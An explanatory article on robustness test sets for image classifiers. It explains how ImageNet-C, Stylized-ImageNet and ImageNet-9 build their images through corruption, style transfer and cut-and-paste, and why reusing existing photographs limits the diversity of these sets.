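# The limits of synthetic image sets for testing the robustness of vision models

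## What is a robustness test set, and where do its images come from?

A robustness test set is a labelled set of images used to measure how far a vision model's accuracy falls when conditions change, for example when a cow stands on a beach instead of in a pasture, or when a drawing replaces a photograph. Most of these sets are for image classifiers, programs that give each picture one name from a fixed list. A classifier, today almost always a neural network, computes a score for each name and picks the name with the highest score. Engineers train it on many pictures already labelled with the correct names, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels.

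Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's highest-scoring category is correct. A classifier that gets 760 of 1,000 images right has a top-1 accuracy of 76%. Older papers often report top-5 error instead. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines this as the share of images whose correct category is not among the model's five highest-scoring categories.

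The list of names usually comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), ImageNet's makers entered the name of each category into several image search engines, and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to get more varied pictures. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture showed the object. Most research uses a subset with 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, and researchers tend to report accuracy on the validation images. The labels are good, with five errors found in a hand check of 1,500 test images.

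This subset was the basis of a yearly contest from 2010. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error at about 5%. The organisers then ended the classification contest.

### What high accuracy can hide

ImageNet's test images came from the internet by the same procedure as its training images, so things that appear together in the training images tend to appear together in the test images too. A classifier can rely on these associations without lowering its test score. For example, cows usually stand on grass, so a model can score well on "cow" by detecting green pasture. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, along with others they noticed while looking through tens of thousands of difficult pictures: classifiers associated feeders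 with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and wood with nails.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Each camera always points at the same patch of ground, so its background hardly changes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other pictures from those locations and from nine new ones in the same region. The classifier misidentified 19.06% of the animal pictures at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates dropped to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first, so scenery is probably not the whole explanation. The cameras also differed in type, and at night some used infrared while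 others used a white flash.

The evidence on texture is more disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) blended the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, and had people and classifiers label the result. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, while 77.9% of those from ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, matched the texture.

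Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the way these images were built. The style transfer spread texture over the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the image than shape did, and the human participants answered by clicking on outline icons. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. With texture smoothed away, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%. These results suggest that the 2018 result reflects a preference that appears when cues conflict, and that it is weaker evidence that classifiers depend on texture in ordinary photographs.

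*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that newer models, which give text answers to questions about images, may still rely on the background, even when the object in question is absent.

### Measuring robustness

Nuisance factors are properties of an image that can change without changing the correct label, such as background, texture, viewpoint, lighting, weather and blur. Researchers measure a model's robustness to a nuisance factor by how little accuracy it loses when that factor changes.

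Suppose classifier A names 90 of 100 objects correctly against their usual backgrounds and 63 of 100 against unusual ones. It has lost 27 percentage points, or 30% of its accuracy. Classifier B goes from 80 to 64, a loss of 16 points, or 20%. B is more robust by both measures, although A is better on ordinary images and almost as good on the unusual ones. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness by the relative drop, whereas *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports the difference in points.

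A drop in accuracy does not by itself identify its cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that accuracy on unusual backgrounds can fall because a model confuses similar classes, with little effect from the background itself, and that high accuracy does not prove the model is attending to the object. To attribute a drop to one factor, the test's makers have to hold the others constant, which is why the source of the images matters.

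A robustness test set can also reuse existing images. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical pictures of its class and tick which of sixteen factors differed. They then analysed the mistakes of about 2,200 models. Mistakes were most strongly associated with differences in texture, unusual subcategories such as breeds, and objects partly hidden behind something else. Differences in background did comparatively little harm, though annotators had ticked background for around 80% of the images. This is somewhat reassuring, but it tells us little about scenes that hardly anyone photographs, because even ImageNet pictures with "unusual" backgrounds show objects where somebody came across them and photographed them.

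### Five sources of images

CLIP is one of two kinds of model often used to make test sets. It scores how well an image matches a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. It equalled the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training images. Researchers now both test CLIP and use its scores to check images.

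A text-to-image model produces a new picture from a written prompt such as "a backpack in the wheat field". Stable Diffusion, which both Zhang and colleagues and Dünkel and colleagues use, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

Test images come from five sources, the newest of which is text-to-image generation. The sources differ in who decides what varies between images and who confirms the correct answer.

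| Source of the images | Who controls the nuisance factors | Who supplies the label |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the web | Whoever made and published the image; the test's makers can only search and select | The uploader's tag or the search term, then human checkers |
| Photographed on request | The test's makers, through instructions to the photographers | The test's makers, who ask for a named object |
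| Altered or recombined from existing images | The test's makers, within the stock of images they have | Whoever labelled the original photograph of the object |
| Rendered from 3D models | The test's makers, who set the camera, light and scene | Whoever named the 3D model |
| Generated from text | The test's makers, through the prompt; the generative model fills in the rest | The writer of the prompt, often with a later check by people or software |

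ObjectNet is the main example of a test set photographed on request. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how crowd-workers photographed objects for it with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Rendering gives the most exact control of any source. But according to Dünkel and colleagues, it requires a 3D model for every class in the test, and some conditions, such as snow, are very hard to render by traditional means.

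Dünkel and colleagues also compare the sources by realism and by how easily one can add classes and conditions. They rate human-collected, rendered and generated images as realistic, but not simple corruptions such as added noise. Of the sources used before their own benchmark, they rate only generated images as both realistic and easy to extend. These ratings are their own judgement, made while introducing a generated test set, and the comparison leaves out images recombined from existing photographs.

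### Images that someone chose to publish

Web-sourced sets are the least artificial of the five types, and three such sets recur in the literature. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded candidates from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people upload sightings of plants and animals, and removed every picture that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. This method needs a large supply of candidates. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures, of which 8,925 got past the filter. Thinning out repeated kinds of error left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those by hand. The images were free to download, but graduate students spent several months on the manual work.

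For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They searched mainly on Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", then had Mechanical Turk workers and graduate students remove incorrect images. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet images in the same classes. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) describes ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, found by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name.

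All three sets contain only images that someone chose to make and publish. This affected even the choice of classes in ImageNet-R. Its makers selected the 200 classes partly by how many renditions existed, and they note that strawberries were easier to find than radiators. Photographs are also biased because people prefer well-lit, sharply focused pictures with the subject in the middle, as Beery and colleagues note. A researcher who wants pictures of a radiator on a beach may find a few, or none, and has no way to get a hundred more.

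Researchers who collect images from the web cannot vary one thing at a time. A cartoon of a lighthouse differs from a photograph of one in its colours, outlines, surface and usually its background, and we cannot tell from the 56 points that the ResNet-50 lost on ImageNet-R how much each difference contributed. Similarly, each photograph in ImageNet-A may be difficult for a different reason. The advantage of web images is that the model's errors cannot be due to artefacts left by software that generated or altered the images for the test.

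### The claim of 2024

Zhang and colleagues introduced ImageNet-D, a test set they generated with Stable Diffusion. They mention the limits of web images and the labour of photographing objects by hand, and accept that synthetic images are cheaper to collect. But they criticise three earlier synthetic sets made from existing photographs: ImageNet-C, which adds distortions such as noise and blur; ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto other backgrounds; and Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces textures. They write that the diversity of such sets is "limited due to their reliance on existing images for attribute extraction" and that the images are "not realistic".

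Either of these two charges could be true without the other. The diversity of a set depends on which combinations of object and nuisance factor it contains, and on how much the pictures of each combination differ. An extracted attribute is a foreground, background, texture or style that the test's makers take from an existing image and reuse in a new one. If none of their source images contains a swimming pool, they cannot paste a bench into one. How severe this limit is depends on the number and variety of the source images. The wording about extraction also fits some of the three sets better than others. ImageNet-9 takes objects and backgrounds from photographs, but ImageNet-C extracts nothing and only degrades the picture it starts from.

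Realism is a property of each individual image. A pasted object may have a rough edge, be the wrong size for its surroundings, or appear where no such object could be. To support the criticism that the older sets lack realism, Zhang and colleagues include a figure that shows examples from those sets next to their own, and the difference is easy to see. But a visible flaw matters to a robustness test only if it changes the model's answer or makes the image so unlike anything outside the test that the answer has no bearing on real use, and a figure of examples cannot establish either.

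## How are test images made from existing photographs?

The three synthetic sets that Zhang and colleagues criticised all start from ImageNet photographs that people have already labelled. Each altered image keeps the label of the photograph that supplied its object, so the makers need no new labels as long as the object stays recognisable. From a second picture, ImageNet-C images take almost nothing, Stylized-ImageNet images take the colours and brushwork of a painting, and ImageNet-9 images take a whole background.

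### ImageNet-C: degrading a photograph

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They made its test images by running programs on ImageNet's validation images. Each program imitates one way a picture can be degraded, which they call a corruption. There are fifteen corruptions in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
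|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the graininess of light itself, errors in stored bits |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a camera that moves sideways or towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, mist, changes in daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Flat lighting, local stretching, enlargement of a small image, heavy file compression |

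Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph yields 75 altered copies, and the 50,000 validation images yield 3.75 million.

Most of the programs that make the test images are short. The software library yamle includes a version adapted from the original code, with the setting for each severity. To add Gaussian noise, the program scales the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, adds an independent random number to each, and clips the results to that range. For full-size images, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.08 at the mildest severity and 0.38 at the strongest. To reduce contrast, the program moves every pixel towards the image's average colour, keeping 40% of the original difference at the mildest severity and 5% at the strongest. To pixelate an image, it shrinks the image to between 60% and 25% of its width, depending on the severity, and enlarges it again.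 To add fog, it generates a new random cloud pattern for each photograph.

An ImageNet-C image has the same object, pose, background and composition as the original photograph. The only additions are the results of a formula and some random numbers, so no second picture is needed. Frost is a small exception. In yamle's version, the program picks one of five stored pictures of frost, crops a random part of it and blends this into the photograph, but it takes no object or scene from another labelled image. The set still depends heavily on existing images, because every object and scene in it was already in ImageNet.

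Some of the images barely differ from the originals, while in others the object is hard to make out. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise has a little compression damage too. They ask researchers not to train networks on the fifteen corruptions, because a network could then score well by adapting to those particular distortions. To let researchers tune a method before testing it, they supply four extra corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

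### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, whereas a change in brightness seldom does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

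$$CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen corruption errors, which researchers usually give as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. The choice of AlexNet is a convention. If the baseline were an imaginary classifier that got every image wrong, the mCE would simply be the average error rate.

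The table shows the calculation for a ResNet-50 on three of the fifteen corruptions. OpenMMLab, which publishes open-source vision software, lists AlexNet's error rates in the source code of *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error*. The corruption errors come from an appendix by Geirhos and colleagues. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error rate for the same corruption gives the ResNet-50's error rate.

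| Corruption | AlexNet's error, averaged over severities | ResNet-50's error, averaged over severities | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.7% | 79.8 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54.2% | 66.1 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.0% | 56.6 |

For fog, 54.2 divided by 81.9 is about 66%. The average over all fifteen corruptions is 76.7%, so the ResNet-50 made roughly three-quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet.

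This does not show that the ResNet-50 is more robust, because it also makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs (23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score, the relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Under Gaussian noise, the ResNet-50's error rises by 46.8 percentage points and AlexNet's by 45.1, which gives a relative corruption error of 104%. Over all fifteen corruptions, the ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness to corruption barely changed between the two networks, and that nearly all the improvement in mCE came from better general accuracy.

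That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet got only 56.5% of the clean images right, so it had less accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet lost about 80% of its clean accuracy and the ResNet-50 lost about 62%, so by that measure the ResNet-50 looks clearly more robust to that corruption.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The leaderboard *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* lists an mCE of 28.2 for DINOv2, a 2023 network trained with extra data. Small differences between published scores may mean little, because *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for the test.

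### Stylized-ImageNet: a photograph with a painting's texture

Style transfer produces an image with the layout of one picture and the look of another. Geirhos and colleagues used it to replace the textures in ImageNet photographs, so that a classifier would have to recognise objects by their shapes. They chose adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017).

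AdaIN changes an image's features, which are the numbers a neural network computes from the pixels. Huang and Belongie pass both the photograph and the painting through the first layers of VGG-19, an existing image classifier. The output for each picture is a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records roughly how strongly one small visual pattern, such as a certain kind of brushstroke, appears at each position. A channel's mean measures how much of the pattern the picture contains, and its standard deviation measures how much the pattern's strength varies from place to place.

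For each channel, AdaIN gives the photograph's features the mean and standard deviation of the painting's features:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\left(\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right) + \mu(y)$$

Here $x$ stands for the photograph's features and $y$ for the painting's, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in a channel. The fraction removes the photograph's mean and standard deviation, and the rest of the formula applies the painting's.

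Suppose a channel responds to thick brushstrokes, and its values at four positions in the photograph are 2, 2, 6 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so the fraction equals −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the painting has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 in this channel, the new values are 7, 7, 13 and 13. The response is now strong everywhere, as it is in the painting, but it is still strongest at the same two positions, so the photograph keeps its layout while its surface changes.

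The result is still a stack of numbers, and a second network, the decoder, turns it back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on about 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings. They ran each output through VGG-19 again and adjusted the decoder to bring two things closer to their targets: the features, which should match those that AdaIN had produced, and the channel means and standard deviations, which should match the painting's. The strength of the effect is adjustable:

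$$T(c, s, \alpha) = g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(c) + \alpha\,\text{AdaIN}(f(c), f(s))\big)$$

where $c$ is the photograph, $s$ the painting, $f$ the VGG-19 layers and $g$ the decoder. With $\alpha = 0$ the decoder tries to reproduce the photograph, and with $\alpha = 1$ it applies the style in full.

Geirhos and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and stylised every ImageNet training and validation image once, each with a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. They chose AdaIN partly for its speed. In Huang and Belongie's tests on a single graphics processor, AdaIN took 0.027 seconds for a small image, including the time to process the painting, while an older method that adjusts the picture little by little took about 14 seconds. At those speeds, stylising all 1.33 million images would take about ten hours with AdaIN and seven months with the older method.

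A stylised image keeps the photograph's label, outlines and arrangement. The painting supplies only two numbers per channel, which contain no information about where anything was, so a boat in the painting should not appear in the result. The outlines of the photograph's background also remain, so a fence behind a cow gets a new surface but stays in place.

Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to check whether stylising removed useful texture. BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that combine evidence from small patches of an image but ignore how the patches fit together. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the correct class was among its five highest-scoring ones) when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised images. An unrestricted ResNet-50 went from 92.9% to 79.0% in the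 same comparison. This is good evidence that a model can no longer identify the class from small patches of a stylised image, but can still identify it from the larger shapes.

The result for a ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs is harder to interpret. Its top-5 accuracy fell to 16.4% on the stylised images, which lacked the textures it had learned but also had a painted style that was absent from its training data. This figure cannot separate the two effects.

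### The cue-conflict images

In Stylized-ImageNet, the painting's texture does not indicate any class. To find out whether a network relies more on texture or shape, Geirhos and colleagues made a separate set of images in which the texture belongs to a different class from the shape. Section 1 gave the main result from this second set, a contrast between people and ResNet-50.

They began with sixteen everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bicycle, bottle and clock. For each category they found ten pictures of an object on a white background and three pictures of a texture, for a total of 160 objects and 48 textures. An animal's texture was usually a close view of its skin or fur. Manufactured objects such as bottles have no characteristic surface, so for these they used pictures crowded with copies of the object. They kept only pictures that four ImageNet-trained networks all classified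 correctly. Otherwise a network might ignore a texture simply because it could not recognise it.

The set contains five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The analysis left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, because they contain no conflict. Because there were so few source pictures, each object appears in eight images on average and each texture in about 27.

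Geirhos and colleagues combined the pictures using the slower, iterative kind of style transfer. It repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels until its features match those of the object picture and certain statistics of its features match those of the texture picture. They deliberately avoided AdaIN, the method used to make Stylized-ImageNet, because they also wanted to test networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Such a network might have done well on AdaIN images just because it was familiar with that method's output.

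Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions. They converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same sixteen categories.

| Who or what classified the images | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
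|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 19% |

The percentages count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network gives the texture's category for 20 images out of 100, the shape's category for 5, and an unrelated category for the other 75. It would score 80% for texture, although most of its answers matched neither. This matters because Geirhos and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

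Geirhos and colleagues also asked another group of people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. These people still chose the shape much of the time, so the human preference for shape does not seem to come from the neutral wording of the original instructions. The researchers also made conflict images without style transfer, by filling an object's silhouette with a texture from another category. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, which suggests that the size of the effect depends partly on how the images are made. The researchers consider the silhouette images much harder to interpret because they do not separate shape from texture as cleanly as the style-transfer images do.

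The last row of the table shows that the preference also depends on training. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet mostly chose the shape.

### ImageNet-9: cutting out objects

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) created ImageNet-9 for *Noise or Signal*, a study of how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. In the dataset's mixed versions, each image shows an object from one photograph pasted onto the background of another. To make these images, they had to find the outline of the object in thousands of photographs.

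Some ImageNet photographs come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people have drawn around the object, but none come with outlines. A box also includes some background, so Xiao and colleagues used an algorithm called GrabCut to find the object's edge. *GrabCut* (2004), by Rother, Kolmogorov and Blake, presented the algorithm as a photo-editing tool that cuts out an object after the user drags a rectangle loosely around it.

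GrabCut treats everything outside the rectangle as background and, to begin with, everything inside it as object. It then builds two colour models, one for each group of pixels, each usually a blend of five clusters of colour. Next it relabels the pixels inside the rectangle to make the following total as small as possible:

$$E = \sum_{n} D_n(\alpha_n) + \gamma \sum_{(m,n)} [\alpha_m \neq \alpha_n]\, e^{-\beta \lVert z_m - z_n \rVert^2}$$

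Here $\alpha_n$ is 1 if pixel $n$ belongs to the object and 0 if it belongs to the background, and $z_n$ is the pixel's colour. The term $D_n$ is low when that colour is common in the colour model for the chosen label. The second sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels and adds a penalty when their labels differ, because the square bracket is 1 for different labels and 0 for matching ones. The penalty is large if the two colours are similar and small if they differ sharply, so the boundary adds the least penalty when it follows a visible edge. The constant $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it shrinks as contrast increases.

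A standard technique called minimum cut finds the labelling with the lowest total for the current colour models. The software then rebuilds the models from the new labels and repeats both steps until the total stops falling. This took twelve rounds for one photograph of a llama.

Rother and colleagues found that the rectangle alone was often sufficient, "but by no means always", so they let the user correct mistakes with a brush. Xiao and colleagues used an existing implementation of GrabCut. They had too many photographs to correct by hand, so they removed the ones that GrabCut segmented incorrectly.

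### Which photographs got in

ImageNet-9 includes only photographs with exactly one bounding box. Most photographs with any boxes had just one, but there were too few of them to fill ImageNet's usual classes. Xiao and colleagues therefore merged 370 of those classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The dog class combines 116 ImageNet classes and the fish class 16, but the researchers removed images at random until each of the nine had 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

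The versions that need a cut-out object also required GrabCut to run successfully and at least half of the bounding box to remain after the usual cropping. For the test images only, the researchers checked the cut-outs by hand and removed those that included a lot of the old background or missed the object altogether.

The background-only versions exclude photographs in which the object's bounding box covers more than 90% of the image, since little would be left to see. They also exclude test images in which another member of the class is still visible, such as a photograph of two dogs where only one has a box.

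These rules probably favour photographs of a single object whose colour stands out from its surroundings. A well-camouflaged animal is hard to separate from the background with GrabCut, so it is less likely to appear in the test.

### The versions of ImageNet-9

From the photographs that passed, Xiao and colleagues made seven altered versions.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-FG | Original | Black |
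| No-FG | Black silhouette | Original |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Original |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with pieces of the background | Original |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Original | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Original | From a random image of the next class in the list |

Only-BG-T (the T stands for "tiled") supplies the backgrounds for all three mixed versions. To make it, the software finds the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the photograph outside the bounding box, repeats the strip until it covers an area the size of the whole image, and uses the result to fill the rectangle where the object was. The repetition is often easy to see. Xiao and colleagues could have used a neural network to fill the gap more smoothly, but they were concerned about what the network might have learned from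 its training images. For example, if they removed an insect from a picture of a flower, the network might paint an insect back in.

A Mixed-Rand image of a dog shows a dog from one photograph in front of scenery from another, and some of that scenery may be a repeated strip. The dog keeps its original pose, lighting, size and position, whether or not they suit the new scene. The software picks the background's class at random, so the background gives no information about the correct answer. In Mixed-Next, the background is consistently misleading. If birds come after dogs in the list of classes, every dog appears in front of a background from a bird photograph.

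Mixed-Same controls for the effects of cutting and pasting, which can leave rough edges around the object and small traces of its old background. Either could lower a classifier's accuracy even if the new background made no difference. Mixed-Same images go through the same process as Mixed-Rand images, so Xiao and colleagues subtract accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Mixed-Same and attribute the gap to the change in the background's class. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on ImageNet.

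Researchers still use these images, and some have made the comparison more controlled. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image that has the same cut-out object in the same place, so only the background differs within a pair. It also uses Only-FG, which has no natural background, as a stricter test.

A black background can also affect the result, since few photographs have a completely black background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) pastes each cut-out object onto three backgrounds: plain black, plain white, and random noise in which broad patches are stronger than fine grain. None of the three contains scenery, so scenery cannot explain why a classifier recognises an object on one background and not on another.

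## Why does reusing existing images limit diversity?

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the older synthetic sets lack diversity because their makers took attributes from existing images. For a robustness test set, "diversity" can mean at least four things:

- How many nuisance factors vary, such as background, texture or lighting.
- How many values each factor takes. A set might use five backgrounds or five thousand.
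- Which combinations of object and value occur. A set that shows dogs only on lawns and boats only on lakes has two objects and two backgrounds, but only two of the four possible combinations.
- How much the images of one combination differ. Twenty pictures of a dog on a beach could show twenty dogs in different poses, or nearly the same picture twenty times.

The three criticised sets are narrow in different ways.

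| | ImageNet-C | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-9 (Mixed-Rand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors that vary | Image quality | Surface texture and colour | Background |
| Values available | 15 corruptions at 5 severities | 79,434 paintings | 4,050 backgrounds |
| Combinations used | Every photograph with every value | One painting per photograph | One background per object |
| Test images of one class with one value | 50 | Rarely more than one | Rarely more than one |

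The number of values depends on what counts as one. Zhang and colleagues used 468 words for backgrounds, each naming a kind of place, such as a wheat field. The 4,050 backgrounds in ImageNet-9 are individual places, and many may look alike, so the larger number does not make ImageNet-9 more diverse. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, object that researchers often call a dataset diverse without saying in what respect. They use Stirling's 2007 scheme, in which diversity depends on how many categories there are, how evenly the items are spread over them, and how different the categories are from one another. If 3,000 of the 4,050 backgrounds were lawns, the set would be much less diverse than its size suggests. Xiao and colleagues gave each of the nine classes in ImageNet-9 the same number of photographs, but this does not balance the kinds of place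 behind the objects.

### More pairings, but no new values

If a test's makers have a photograph of a dog on a lawn and another of a fish in a tank, they can cut and paste to make two new images, a dog in a tank and a fish on a lawn. This doubles the number of combinations, but there are still only two objects and two backgrounds. Recombining the photographs cannot add a new background, such as a beach.

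A set of *n* photographs supplies *n* objects and *n* backgrounds, which make *n*² pairings. ImageNet-9 has 4,050 test photographs, 450 in each of nine classes, so there are at most 4,050² = 16,402,500 pairings, including the 4,050 original ones. The three mixed versions together contain 12,150 test images, less than 0.1% of that total. One more photograph would allow 8,101 new pairings but add only one new background.

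Xiao and colleagues could therefore have made over a thousand times as many images without taking new photographs. But every background would still come from a photograph of a dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate or fish. Those photographs cover a wide range of places, since people take cars and guitars almost everywhere. Refrigerator interiors and operating theatres are probably rare or missing, though, and recombining existing images cannot add them.

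The extra pairings are still useful because they can expose errors that the original photographs do not. For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, and some failures are to be expected with so many backgrounds to try. The differences between backgrounds are more informative. The most misleading insect background fooled a ResNet-50 on 52% of the non-insect objects, while most insect backgrounds fooled it far less often. If a few backgrounds cause a large share of the errors, one missing background could matter more than millions of missing pairings.

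The objects and backgrounds in a recombined set can come from different photographs. Xiao and colleagues describe an earlier set, Waterbirds, which combines birds from one dataset with land and water scenes from another. Someone could extend ImageNet-9 in the same way, with photographs of places that contain none of the nine kinds of object. This answers much of the objection to ImageNet-9 in particular, but each new value still requires an existing photograph of it, whereas a text-to-image model needs only a new phrase in the prompt.

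### Photographs that the cutting tool cannot handle

An object can be reused from a photograph only if software can separate it from its background. Xiao and colleagues dropped photographs when GrabCut could not cut out the object cleanly. The dropped photographs are unlikely to be a random selection, because GrabCut has trouble with objects that blend into the background.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 bird photographs show a bird against open sky and 200 show one among leaves. If the software succeeds on 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, 720 sky photographs and 60 leaf photographs remain. The share of leaf photographs falls from 20% to under 8%, and these were probably the harder ones to recognise.

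Recombining existing images can restore only some of the missing combinations. The makers of an image set can paste a bird from a sky photograph onto a background of leaves, but the bird keeps its original pose, lighting and viewpoint, so it may be in flight, lit from above and seen from below. Cutting out an object therefore lets the makers change its background, but not its pose and lighting independently of each other.

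The filtering also led to the removal of photographs that GrabCut had handled well. Xiao and colleagues trimmed every version of the dataset to the size of the smallest one left after filtering, and removed images at random from the larger classes so that all nine were the same size. A class with many failed cut-outs could therefore reduce the number of photographs in the other eight.

The backgrounds in the mixed images are also somewhat simpler than the places in the photographs, because a repeated strip fills the object's place. If that strip shows only sky, the middle of the new background is sky too, even if the object stood in a street.

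Xiao and colleagues suggest looking for better tools, which would help with all of these problems. Some other researchers have avoided GrabCut's failures by using outlines drawn by people, but these are hard to collect and did not exist for ImageNet. A perfect tool would keep the camouflaged birds and the cluttered scenes, but it would not add any places missing from the original photographs.

For their cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues also kept only source pictures that four networks all classified correctly. As a result, unusual-looking cats and oddly shaped bottles are probably under-represented.

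### Why style transfer cannot change the scene

Stylized-ImageNet has far more textures than the other sets have values for any property they vary. Its 79,434 paintings and ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs can be paired in nearly four billion ways, of which Geirhos and colleagues used 50,000. But their method, AdaIN, cannot move the object, however many paintings are available.

For each channel, Huang and Belongie's method takes only a mean and a standard deviation from the painting, and it stretches and shifts every value in the channel by the same amounts. In the earlier example of a channel with the values 2, 2, 6 and 6, no painting could make the first two values differ or raise them above the last two.

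Applying the same change to every part of an image cannot replace its background. Turning a pasture into a beach, for example, would require removing a fence in one corner and adding waves in another while leaving the cow alone. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that Stylized-ImageNet cannot control global factors such as the background.

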